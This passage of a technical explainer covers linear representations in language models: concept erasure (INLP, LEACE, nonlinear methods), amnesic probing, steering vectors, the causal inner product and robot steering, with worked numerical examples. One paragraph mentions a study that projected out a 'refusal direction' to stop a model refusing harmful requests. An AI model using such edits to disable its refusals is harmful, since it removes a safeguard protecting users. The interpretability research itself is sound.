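One round is usually not enough, because a probe needs only one good direction and other directions may carry the same information. In the four-word example, a support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier Ravfogel and colleagues used for word vectors, finds weights proportional to (2, 3) because it places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest words, "nurse" and "boss". Projecting out (2, 3) moves both words to (0, 0), but "nanny" and "captain" remain on opposite sides of the origin, so a second probe can still separate them. A second round removes the one remaining dimension, along with all the other information in the vectors.

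On real word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on words with a strong male or female bias. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing only ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered it to 80.7%. After all 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender from the vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

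The number of rounds doesn't establish Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, because a different choice of direction can hide gender in fewer rounds. In the example, the female words average (1.5, 3.5) and the male words average (−1.5, −3.5), so the mean-difference vector is (3, 7). Projecting it out sends "nurse" and "captain" to (0.60, −0.26), and "nanny" and "boss" to (−0.60, 0.26). This single projection hides the gender label and keeps one dimension of other information.

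*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports the same effect in word vectors. One projection along the mean difference hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, though INLP scored better on one test of stereotyped associations. Part of INLP's extra damage comes from its probes. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes put some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept, so projecting out the probe's weights also removes part of those features.

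### Linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when a linear reader has nothing left to use. They say that activations linearly guard a feature if no linear reader does better than the best constant guess. In the notation used earlier for the formation of a feature, this means that

E[ ℓ( W·a(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≥ min over c of E[ ℓ( c, y(x) ) ]

for every W and b and every convex penalty ℓ. A penalty is convex if the average of two guesses never costs more than the average of their two penalties. The squared error and the penalty used in logistic regression are both convex.

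Their theorem is that activations linearly guard a feature exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, with y equal to 1 or 0 and p the share of texts that have it,

Cov(a, y) = p (1 − p) (μ₊ − μ₋),

so the covariance is zero exactly when the average activations with and without the feature are equal.

The proof that equal averages are sufficient takes three steps. First, replacing any linear reader's scores within each group with the group's average score does not increase the average penalty, because the penalty is convex. For example, if two texts with the feature get scores of −2 and 2, the logistic penalties are 2.13 and 0.13, which average 1.13. If both texts get a score of 0, the average penalty is 0.69. Second, because the reader is linear, the average score of a group equals the score of its average activation. Third,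 if both groups have the same average activation, they get the same score, which is a constant guess, so no linear reader can beat the best constant. The second step fails for nonlinear readers, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

Equal averages are also necessary. When a logistic probe starts at the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero, the slope of the average penalty with respect to the weights is −Cov(a, y). If the covariance isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the penalty, so the probe predicts better than the constant guess.

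### The LEACE edit

Many edits make the averages equal, including the useless one that sends every activation to the same point. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

r(a) = a − S⁺ P S (a − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that still covary with the feature, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature with mean-difference vector δ, the formula simplifies to

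r(a) = a − [ δ · Σ⁻¹(a − μ) / δ · Σ⁻¹δ ] δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The fraction in brackets is the reading of a probe with weights Σ⁻¹δ, the same kind of adjustment that Marks and Tegmark made to their truth probes. LEACE thus measures the feature along one direction and subtracts it along another.

In the French example, δ is (3, 4), μ is (2.5, 3) and Σ⁻¹δ is (0, 1), because the second entry alone distinguishes the languages. The fraction is (second entry − 3) / 4, which is 0.5 for both French phrases and −0.5 for both English ones. The French activation (5, 5) becomes (5, 5) − 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3), and its English partner (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 3). The other pair ends up at (1.5, 3). The two phrases are still 2 apart, as they were in each language. Ordinary projection shrinks this distance to 1.6. Even with a shift that keeps the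 overall average the same, it also changes the activations more, by an average squared distance of 6.61 compared with 6.25.

Belrose and colleagues tested the edit on the language model BERT, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognized the profession of women and of men in the same profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points.

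That fairness result is fragile. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers only averages over the whole dataset. The overall averages for women and men could match even if women's activations lay to one side of men's among nurses and to the other side among surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this, so they trained each probe on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes global guardedness from a condition that must hold within each category of the task.

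Erasure also removes task information when the feature and the task are correlated. For example, removing the gender difference removes some of the difference between nurses and surgeons. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a second constraint, that the edit must preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label. This tended to keep accuracy higher when the correlation was strong, but it also deliberately preserves information statistically tied to gender.

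### What the guarantee leaves out

In the Othello example, a disc's two numbers, each +1 or −1, were equal for black and different for white. The two numbers average (0, 0) for each colour, so colour is already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. A nonlinear probe can still read the colour from the product of the two numbers.

A later layer of the same model can do something similar. One neuron can apply a ReLU to the sum of the two numbers, and another can apply a ReLU to minus the sum. Their outputs add up to 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one, so a linear probe can read the colour again after one layer. Erasing a feature at layer 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will fail at layer 6.

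A classifier's labels can still leak the feature after erasure. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that linear guarding limits this leak when a downstream classifier chooses between two labels, but not when it chooses among several. In the Othello example, a four-way classifier could give each corner of the square its own label, which would reveal the colour to anyone who sees the label.

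The restriction to convex penalties also matters, because the number of mistakes is not a convex penalty. Suppose a linear reader gives scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 to four texts with a feature, and 0 to four texts without it. Both groups average zero, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight texts correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about AUROC in general. A logistic probe trained on these scores would give every text the same probability, so someone who checks an erasure only by training probes in the usual way would miss the remaining information. Features stored in the magnitude of an activation can survive erasure for a related reason.

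Weakening a feature also doesn't erase it. If an edit halves the dot product with a direction, a new probe can double its weight to compensate. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested an edit that shrinks directions without deleting them, on three models and seven features. Probes retrained after the edit had a balanced accuracy of 0.893, the same as before. LEACE and INLP did make the features harder to read on held-out data, but the paper distinguishes this from removing the information altogether.

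### Nonlinear erasure and its costs

To stop every possible reader, an edit has to make the activations statistically independent of the feature. An early approach applied a fixed nonlinear function to the activations, such as one that multiplies pairs of entries, and then performed linear erasure on the result. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this only stops readers that are linear after that function, and another nonlinear reader can still find the feature.

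Their own method, Obliviator, uses a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Ordinary covariance compares the activation itself with the feature, and it is zero in the Othello example. HSIC compares a large family of smooth functions of the activation with functions of the feature, so it detects that the product of the two numbers varies with colour. For a rich enough family, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the feature are independent. Akbari and colleagues train a series of small networks to transform the activations z. In outline, each tries to minimize

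HSIC(z, unwanted feature) − HSIC(z, task label).

Because they erase gradually, they can measure how much task accuracy falls with each step. They report higher task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. They also report that erasure loses less accuracy on the activations of more capable language models, which keep different kinds of information better separated. The output is a new set of vectors that suits a separate classifier. It's less clear that these vectors could be put back into the language model, because its later layers were trained on the old ones.

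Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, took a smaller step beyond linear erasure with QLEACE, which removes everything that a quadratic function could use, such as differences in variance between groups. They applied LEACE and QLEACE to image datasets and trained new networks on the edited data. LEACE consistently slowed learning. QLEACE slowed it for simple networks, but also injected more complex information about the class labels, which more sophisticated networks learned to use.

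Other recent work has different limitations. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an edit that guarantees perfect erasure, but only if the distribution of the activations is known and has finitely many possible values. The distribution is hard to estimate from a small sample. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses only projections because a nonlinear edit may damage unrelated information, and it describes the general problem as largely open. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) combines erasure with steering by training an encoder to remove the feature and a decoder that can put back a chosen value. It describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited.

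Belrose and colleagues suspect that LEACE has no nonlinear counterpart that works on all data. In the worst case, activations could contain a feature in encrypted form, so that only a reader with the key could recover it. An eraser designed without knowledge of how the data arose would have no practical way to find the feature, let alone remove it without destroying everything else. Trained networks probably don't encrypt their features, but a method that works on all data would have to handle this case too.

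### Erasure as a test of use

If a model needs a feature, removing it should make the model worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the final layer with INLP and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. Because any large edit might do harm, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

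| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label), % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure, % | After random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

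Without any edit, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%. A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases far better than chance, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. The model therefore represents this feature but doesn't need its linearly readable form at the final layer, although it may have used it earlier. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses something in the directions removed. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and deleting 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much.

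Accuracy was so high in these tests because the model could see the correct word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything from the model's representations. It fell to 56.2% when they removed information about where phrases end, compared with 57.3% when they removed random directions. So phrase boundaries may matter slightly for the task BERT was trained on.

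Conclusions also depend on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test one layer at a time, with 18 part-of-speech types. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and had the greatest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had little effect until layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11. LEACE's result is more credible because it removes much less unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this, since mean projection and LEACE both passed control tests that INLP failed.

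Later layers may reconstruct a feature that was erased at only one layer, so Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They computed the edits layer by layer, fitting each one to activations that the earlier edits had changed. The table gives the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

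| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an eraser that ignores correlations between entries | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and point out that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect. LEACE may exaggerate it too. With the edit, Pythia 12B does worse than a predictor that ignores context, and losing only part-of-speech information seems unlikely to cause that. The edits probably also push the activations outside the range the later layers were trained on.

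If behaviour stays the same after a successful linear erasure, the model may still be using the feature. It may rely on a nonlinear trace, or attention may bring the information back from tokens that the edit didn't touch. This means only that the model did not need the information a linear reader could have found at the edited location.

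## Whether the methods follow from the one claim

Parallel word differences, linear probes and steering vectors are all called "linear representation", but Veitch (2023) remarked in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that they "a priori do not obviously have anything to do with each other". Parallel differences are a property of a model's vocabulary. A probe depends on how activations vary with a feature across a set of texts, and a steering vector depends on what the later layers do with an edited activation. Any one of them could exist without the other two. Veitch and two colleagues at the University of Chicago worked out conditions under which all three agree.

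### From word differences to a probe

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, begin with the last step of a language model, where it turns its final activation λ into probabilities for the next word. The model has a learned output vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, and it computes

P(y | λ) = exp( λ · γ(y) ) / Z.

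This formula is the softmax, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is the same for every word, so it cancels when one word's probability is divided by another's. The log-odds of "queen" against "king", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are therefore

log [ P(queen | λ) / P(king | λ) ] = λ · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) ).

Suppose the output vectors of all counterfactual pairs for gender differ along one direction g, so that γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the other differences all equal αg, where α is positive but may vary from pair to pair. The log-odds for every pair are then α (λ · g), which is what a logistic probe with weights g computes. The parallel word differences therefore give a probe without any training.

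The probe predicts which word of a pair the model would choose next, which is narrower than predicting whether the text is about a woman. But if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a trained gender probe could use the language to predict gender. This probe has the advantage that it would not pick up that correlation, because g comes only from the word pairs.

### From a probe to a steering vector

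Adding a vector s to λ changes the log-odds of each pair by the dot product of s with the pair's difference. To change only gender, s must have a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with the direction of every other concept that can vary independently of gender.

An invented vocabulary of four words, "king", "queen" and their French translations "roi" and "reine", shows why g itself may not work. The gender difference is (2, 0) in both languages, and the difference between English and French is (1, 1) for both genders. If λ starts at (0, 0), every word has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.25.

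| Word | Output vector | Score after adding (1, −1) | Score after adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| reine | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |

Both edits raise the log-odds of the female word by 2 in each language. Adding (1, −1) leaves the combined probability of the two French words at 50%. Adding (1, 0), which points along the word difference, raises it to 73%, so the model also becomes more likely to answer in French. The word difference is therefore the right vector for reading gender but not for changing it.

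Park and colleagues define the steering direction with pairs of contexts instead of pairs of words, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts should change the model's prediction about gender without changing its predictions about any other separable concept. Park and colleagues prove that if the activations of all such pairs differ along one direction, this direction has the required dot products. Adding it raises the probability of each female word relative to its male partner and leaves the odds for the other concepts unchanged. Pairs that meet the condition exactly are hard to find, so they looked for a way to calculate the steering vector from the words.

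### The causal inner product

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable, as the four words show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

A causal inner product is a modified dot product, u · (Mv) for some matrix M, under which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. If g is the direction for gender and h is the direction of any concept separable from it, then g · (Mh) = 0. The vector Mg therefore has a dot product of zero with every such h and a positive dot product with g, so it is the steering vector for gender. The same matrix converts every other word difference into its steering vector.

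The ordinary dot product has no special claim to this role. Multiplying all the output vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the final activations by the inverse of its transpose, gives exactly the same probabilities. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over the other, although the angles between output vectors differ. Park and colleagues therefore estimate M from the vocabulary, as the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the output vectors:

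M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

For the four words, this matrix turns the gender difference (2, 0) into (2, −2), which points in the direction that did not change the language. The matrix works because gender and language are uncorrelated among these words.

The derivation needs all of the following:

- The activation feeds directly into the softmax, which is true only at the last layer.
- The concept has two values, the output word reveals which one applies, and single-token word pairs exist for it. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", for example, so "princess" has no output vector. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) names the restriction to such pairs as the first limitation of the approach.
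- The word differences for each concept are parallel. This is the linear representation hypothesis itself, in one of its forms, and the proof assumes it.
- To convert word differences into steering vectors, each concept needs enough separable partners for their directions, together with its own, to span the whole space. With 4,096 numbers per activation, that means 4,095 partners.
- The estimate of M requires a full set of 4,096 concepts that are all separable from one another. It also requires that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary shows no correlation between separable concepts. Even then, 4,096 scale factors remain free, and Park and colleagues set them all to one without a principle for doing so.

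The last two premises fit poorly with superposition. If a model has more mutually separable concepts than dimensions, no inner product can make them all perpendicular, so a causal inner product can be at best approximate.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) explains why word differences should be parallel by tracing the linear structure to the softmax and the training objective, again only for the last layer.

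### Evidence at the last layer

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, 22 of them from the BATS analogy benchmark. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well that pair's difference lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the differences lined up much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as a bus and its seats. Some concepts had very few pairs, and pronouns and their possessives had only four.

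They also took passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and calculated the dot product of each passage's final activation with the French-to-Spanish word difference. These dot products separated the two languages, but those with the male-to-female direction did not. The passages were not matched pairs, and nobody had fitted the direction to them, so this is good evidence that a direction found from word differences can work as a probe.

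The steering experiment used 15 prompts that "king" would complete. Adding a small amount of the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable word, and at twice that amount "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman" but was never "queen". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose as predicted, and those of "King" against "king" stayed nearly constant.

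That last result adds less than it seems to, because adding s at the last layer changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by exactly s · (γ(King) − γ(king)), whatever the prompt. The experiment therefore measures again whether gender and capitalization are perpendicular under the estimated inner product.

Perpendicularity is weak evidence, because random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular anyway. Lee and colleagues report that random concepts can be nearly perpendicular too, and that whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, can produce near-perpendicularity even for concepts that aren't separable. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the effect of whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues further that this kind of perpendicularity occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not. But randomness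 does not explain why related concepts, such as different verb endings or pairs of languages, kept clearly non-zero inner products in LLaMA-2.

The larger gap is that Park and colleagues say they do not address the middle layers, where linear structure is clearest. Lee and colleagues add that when researchers have found nonlinear representations in experiments, it was most often in the last layers, so the theory covers the layer where the evidence is most mixed.

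### One dataset, every method

In the middle layers, researchers have labelled activations but no softmax to reason from. A small artificial dataset shows what the methods have in common in this setting. Half of its activations lack a feature and average (0, 0), and the other half have it and average (2, 0). Both groups are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in each entry and a correlation of 0.8 between the two entries. The hypothesis holds about as neatly as it could, since the feature's only effect is to shift the activations by δ = (2, 0).

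Subtraction recovers δ easily if the two members of each pair match in everything else. If they don't, the difference within a single pair varies around (2, 0) with a standard deviation of 1.4 in each entry. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.14.

Reading the feature works better with both entries than with the mean-difference direction (1, 0), which uses only the first. The second entry has the same distribution in both groups, but it is correlated with variation in the first entry that is unrelated to the feature. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first therefore cancels much of that variation. For example, the activation (1.6, 1.5) has a first entry above the halfway point of 1, which suggests that the feature is present. But its second entry is also high, which suggests that the first would be high regardless of the feature. The corrected score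 is 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.4, which is below the halfway point and suggests that the feature is absent.

In general, a reader with weights w puts a gap of w · δ between the group averages, and its scores have a standard deviation of √(w · Σw) within each group, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of the two, and the weights that maximize the ratio are

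w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here Σ⁻¹δ is (5.56, −4.44), which points in the direction (1, −0.8). With weights of (1, −0.8), the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Each group's average is therefore 1.67 standard deviations from the halfway point, and the reader is 95% accurate. The mean-difference reader has the same gap but a standard deviation of 1, so it is 84% accurate.

| Direction | Accuracy as a reader | Where steering moves the average (0, 0) | Accuracy of a new reader after projecting the direction out |
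|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 84% | (2, 0) | 50% |
| Best reader, (1, −0.8) | 95% | (1.22, −0.98) | 68% |

For steering, the ranking reverses. Adding (2, 0) to the activations without the feature gives them exactly the distribution of the activations with it, and raises the best reader's score by 2. Moving along the reader's weights until its score has risen by 2 takes the average to (1.22, −0.98) instead. The reader's score doesn't distinguish the two edits, but moving along the weights lowers the second entry by almost one standard deviation. If that entry represents politeness, for example, the edit also makes the text ruder.

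Erasure goes wrong for the same reason. Projecting out the reader's weights removes only the part of δ that lies along them and leaves a difference of (0.78, 0.98) between the group averages. Steering along the weights misses (2, 0) by the same vector. Along the direction (0.8, 1), the remaining gap is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.71, so a new reader can still reach 68% accuracy.

LEACE reduces a linear probe's accuracy to 50%, as its theorem guarantees, by replacing the first entry with 1 + 0.8 × the second. Projecting out the mean difference also reduces accuracy to 50%, but it changes the activations more. After either edit, even a nonlinear probe can't distinguish the groups, because the groups here differ only in their averages.

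The hypothesis determines δ, but the best reader also depends on Σ, which describes everything else that varies in the dataset. The two directions coincide only if multiplying δ by Σ changes only its length, as it would here if the correlation were zero. The best reader can also change even if the feature's direction stays the same. If new texts had a correlation of −0.8, the weights (1, −0.8) would be only 72% accurate on them, while the mean difference would still reach 84%.

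### Reading and writing directions

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors and interpreted the weights as a map of where the brain processed something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) showed that such maps can be badly misleading. A sensor that picks up only noise may get a large weight because the classifier uses it to cancel the noise in other sensors, just as the reader above uses the second entry.

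Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. In the artificial dataset, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference again. A researcher can therefore convert a good probe's reading direction into a writing direction before steering. The conversion is only as good as the probe and the covariance estimate. It also recovers how activations differ in the dataset, including any differences caused by correlated features.

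The example may explain why logistic probes detected truth in LLaMA-2-13B about as well as mean differences did but changed the model's answers much less. It doesn't prove the cause, because the later layers may also respond differently to the two directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction for image models. In many of them, a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept, but this doesn't guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating it. That also requires the differences between counterfactual pairs to point the same way.

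### The same directions on three tests

In 2023, researchers compared how well several directions for one concept worked for reading, steering and removing it. They used the Utility dataset of paired short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, a person forgets to wear a protective mask when visiting either a nursing home or a pet store. They put each scenario into a prompt about how much happiness it contained and saved Llama-2-7b-chat's activations at every layer.

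They found directions in six ways. One subtracted the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" and needed no training data. The others were the mean difference, logistic regression, and three methods based on finding the main pattern of variation or clusters. They used random directions as a baseline.

On about 4,800 test pairs, logistic regression picked the more pleasant scenario with around 83% accuracy, "Love" minus "Hate" with around 78%, and random directions with around 60% in the later layers. Most of the directions were similar at layer 15, but the logistic regression direction had low cosine similarity with all the others.

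To test steering, the researchers had the model continue 500 scenarios with each direction added or subtracted, and a separate classifier compared how positive the two continuations were. Most directions worked, and they worked best in the middle layers. The logistic direction did significantly worse than the others in later layers, although it was the most accurate probe. Positive sentiment is only a proxy for pleasantness, so this test is less exact than the first.

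The methods differed most on the removal test. The researchers projected out each direction and trained a new classifier on data they had not used to find that direction. Projecting out the logistic direction, or "Love" minus "Hate", made no detectable difference. Projecting out the mean difference worked well, as did projecting out the main direction of variation among the pair differences. Even LEACE left the new classifier's accuracy above 50%, because making the averages equal on one sample does not make them exactly equal on another. When the researchers trained the classifier on the same data they had used for the edit, accuracy fell to about 50%.

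"Love" minus "Hate" could read and steer but not erase, and a slightly wrong direction in the artificial dataset behaves similarly. The direction (0.98, 0.17), ten degrees away from the mean difference, still reads the concept with 81% accuracy. Moving two units along it takes the average to (1.97, 0.35), close to the target. But after it is projected out, a new reader still reaches 58% accuracy instead of 50%. With thousands of dimensions, a classifier has many more directions in which to find what a slightly wrong projection missed. Removal is therefore the strictest of the three tests of a direction, though one concept in one model can't show how large the differences usually are.

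### Steering in the space of average words

A later paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), returns to the last layer and examines how a probe should be used for steering. It calls adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". The weights are a rule for turning activations into scores, so they are a different kind of object from an activation, even though both are lists of the same length.

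Their alternative, dual steering, uses the average output vector. Each activation λ gives every word a probability, and averaging the output vectors with those probabilities gives

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y), summed over all words y.

Dual steering adds the probe's weights to φ(λ) and then solves for the activation that produces this new average. In the four-word vocabulary, φ starts at (1.5, 0.5). Adding (0.76, 0), a multiple of the gender direction, gives (2.26, 0.5). The activation with that average is (1, −1), the edit that changed gender without changing the language.

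They prove that, among all activations with the desired probe score, this method picks the one whose word probabilities stay closest to the original ones. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Under further assumptions, the method also changes everything except the target concept as little as possible. After "He is my", for example, an ideal edit would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

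To find the new activation, the method takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ,

where β is the probe's weight vector and ε is small. The causal inner product also multiplies by an inverse covariance, but it counts every word in the vocabulary equally. Dual steering weights words by their current probability and recalculates the covariance at each step. When the model gives almost all the probability to a few words, this covariance becomes degenerate and the equation may have no solution. Adding a small constant to its diagonal gets around the problem, at the price of departing from the exact method.

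The experiments used the language model Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. Both ordinary and dual steering made the target concept more likely, but dual steering disturbed the other probabilities less. On a prompt ending in "build and", ordinary steering meant to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains" gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to". Ordinary steering from a photo of a cat to one of a dog passed through a stage where the best match was a photo of both animals.

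Ordinary steering often did well when the vector was a mean difference between activations rather than a difference between average output vectors. This makes sense if a difference between activations is already the right kind of object to add to an activation. Ordinary steering with this vector still changed the ranking of unrelated words, so dual steering kept an advantage.

The theorem assumes a probe that gives the correct probability of the concept for every possible activation, which the paper calls a stringent requirement. The method also needs output vectors, so nobody can apply it at layer 15 without changing it.

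### What a change of coordinates preserves

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a similar distinction without relying on the softmax. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ on which changes to a network's internal numbers count as mere changes of description.

Suppose a simple network doubles the first entry of every activation, and the next layer halves its weights on that entry. The network still computes the same function. In the artificial dataset, the mean difference changes from (2, 0) to (4, 0) and the best reader from (1, −0.8) to (0.5, −0.8), so the cosine between them falls from 0.78 to 0.53. A researcher who reports that a probe "agrees" with a steering vector because their cosine is high is therefore relying on a particular choice of coordinates.

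More generally, if every activation a becomes Aa for an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same readings. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors stays consistent under all such changes, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. Conversion requires an inner product, which is not part of the hypothesis. The causal inner product and the covariance of the data are two ways to choose one.

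Students then look for unstated choices in published work. One study of how language models refuse harmful requests added a mean-difference vector at its full length to cause refusal and projected out the same vector's direction to prevent it. The study treated both results as evidence for one refusal direction, but only the addition depends on the vector's length. Contrastive activation addition equalizes the lengths of vectors across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer from layer to layer. Activation addition does not standardize length. The same multiplier can therefore produce very different edits in two papers.

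One objection is that researchers study a single trained network, whose coordinates are fixed. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that an angle is then a fact about that set of weights, and that anyone who wants to generalize has to show that it stays stable across training runs. How much this matters depends on where in the network the angle is measured. Inside attention heads, large changes of coordinates leave the model's output unchanged, so cosines there are weak evidence about what the model computes. In the residual stream, the rescaling before each layer rules out changes such as doubling a single entry, so cosines there are more informative. The paper makes an argument and audits examples, but it does not measure how often a careless comparison has led to a wrong result.

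### Decoding and control in a robot

A robot allows a more direct test, because steering changes its movements, which can be measured in millimetres. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenVLA-OFT, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces eight robot actions at a time. In a simulated task, the robot had to put two mugs on two plates.

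Linear probes could read the mugs' current positions from the model's last layer, but they were poor at predicting where the mugs would be after the next actions. A probe that also took the planned actions into account did much better, raising the share of variation explained in the white mug's height from 0.64 to 0.95. Nonlinear methods for predicting the mugs' movement added little.

Jeong and colleagues then tried several ways of steering the robot, always changing the activation by the same amount. The most successful method combined the probe with the action head, the small network that turns the activation into actions. It calculated which change to the activation would make the head produce actions that, according to the probe, would increase the chosen quantity. The table gives the median effect in millimetres, and the second column shows the effect of the best small change according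 to the simulator.

| Quantity to increase | Simulator | Probe and action head | Probe alone | Probe for current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the robot's hand | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 |
| Height of the white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 |
| Closeness of the other mug to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 |

Adding the probe's own direction, a common practice with language models, achieved between 4% and about 75% of the full method's effect. Steering with the direction used to read the current value sometimes moved the mug the wrong way. Since the probes were accurate, the failures must come from how the action head responds to the activation, which a probe doesn't measure.

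The full method raised the chosen quantity steadily in 138 of 140 tests, but that is not evidence for one fixed steering direction, because the method calculates a new direction for every state of the robot and almost any smooth system has some direction that works locally. The tests also covered only one task, with 20 states per quantity. Researchers can rarely take the same shortcut with language models, because steering at a middle layer means accounting for many more layers than one small action head.

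## Features that occupy several dimensions

A single vector can represent the change from false to true, but not the step from each day of the week to the next. If adding a vector v moved every day to the next one, adding it seven times would have to bring Monday back to Monday, so 7v would be zero and v would do nothing. The same argument ruled out a single vector for opposites. Several language models instead arrange the days in a circle.

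### Seven days on a circle

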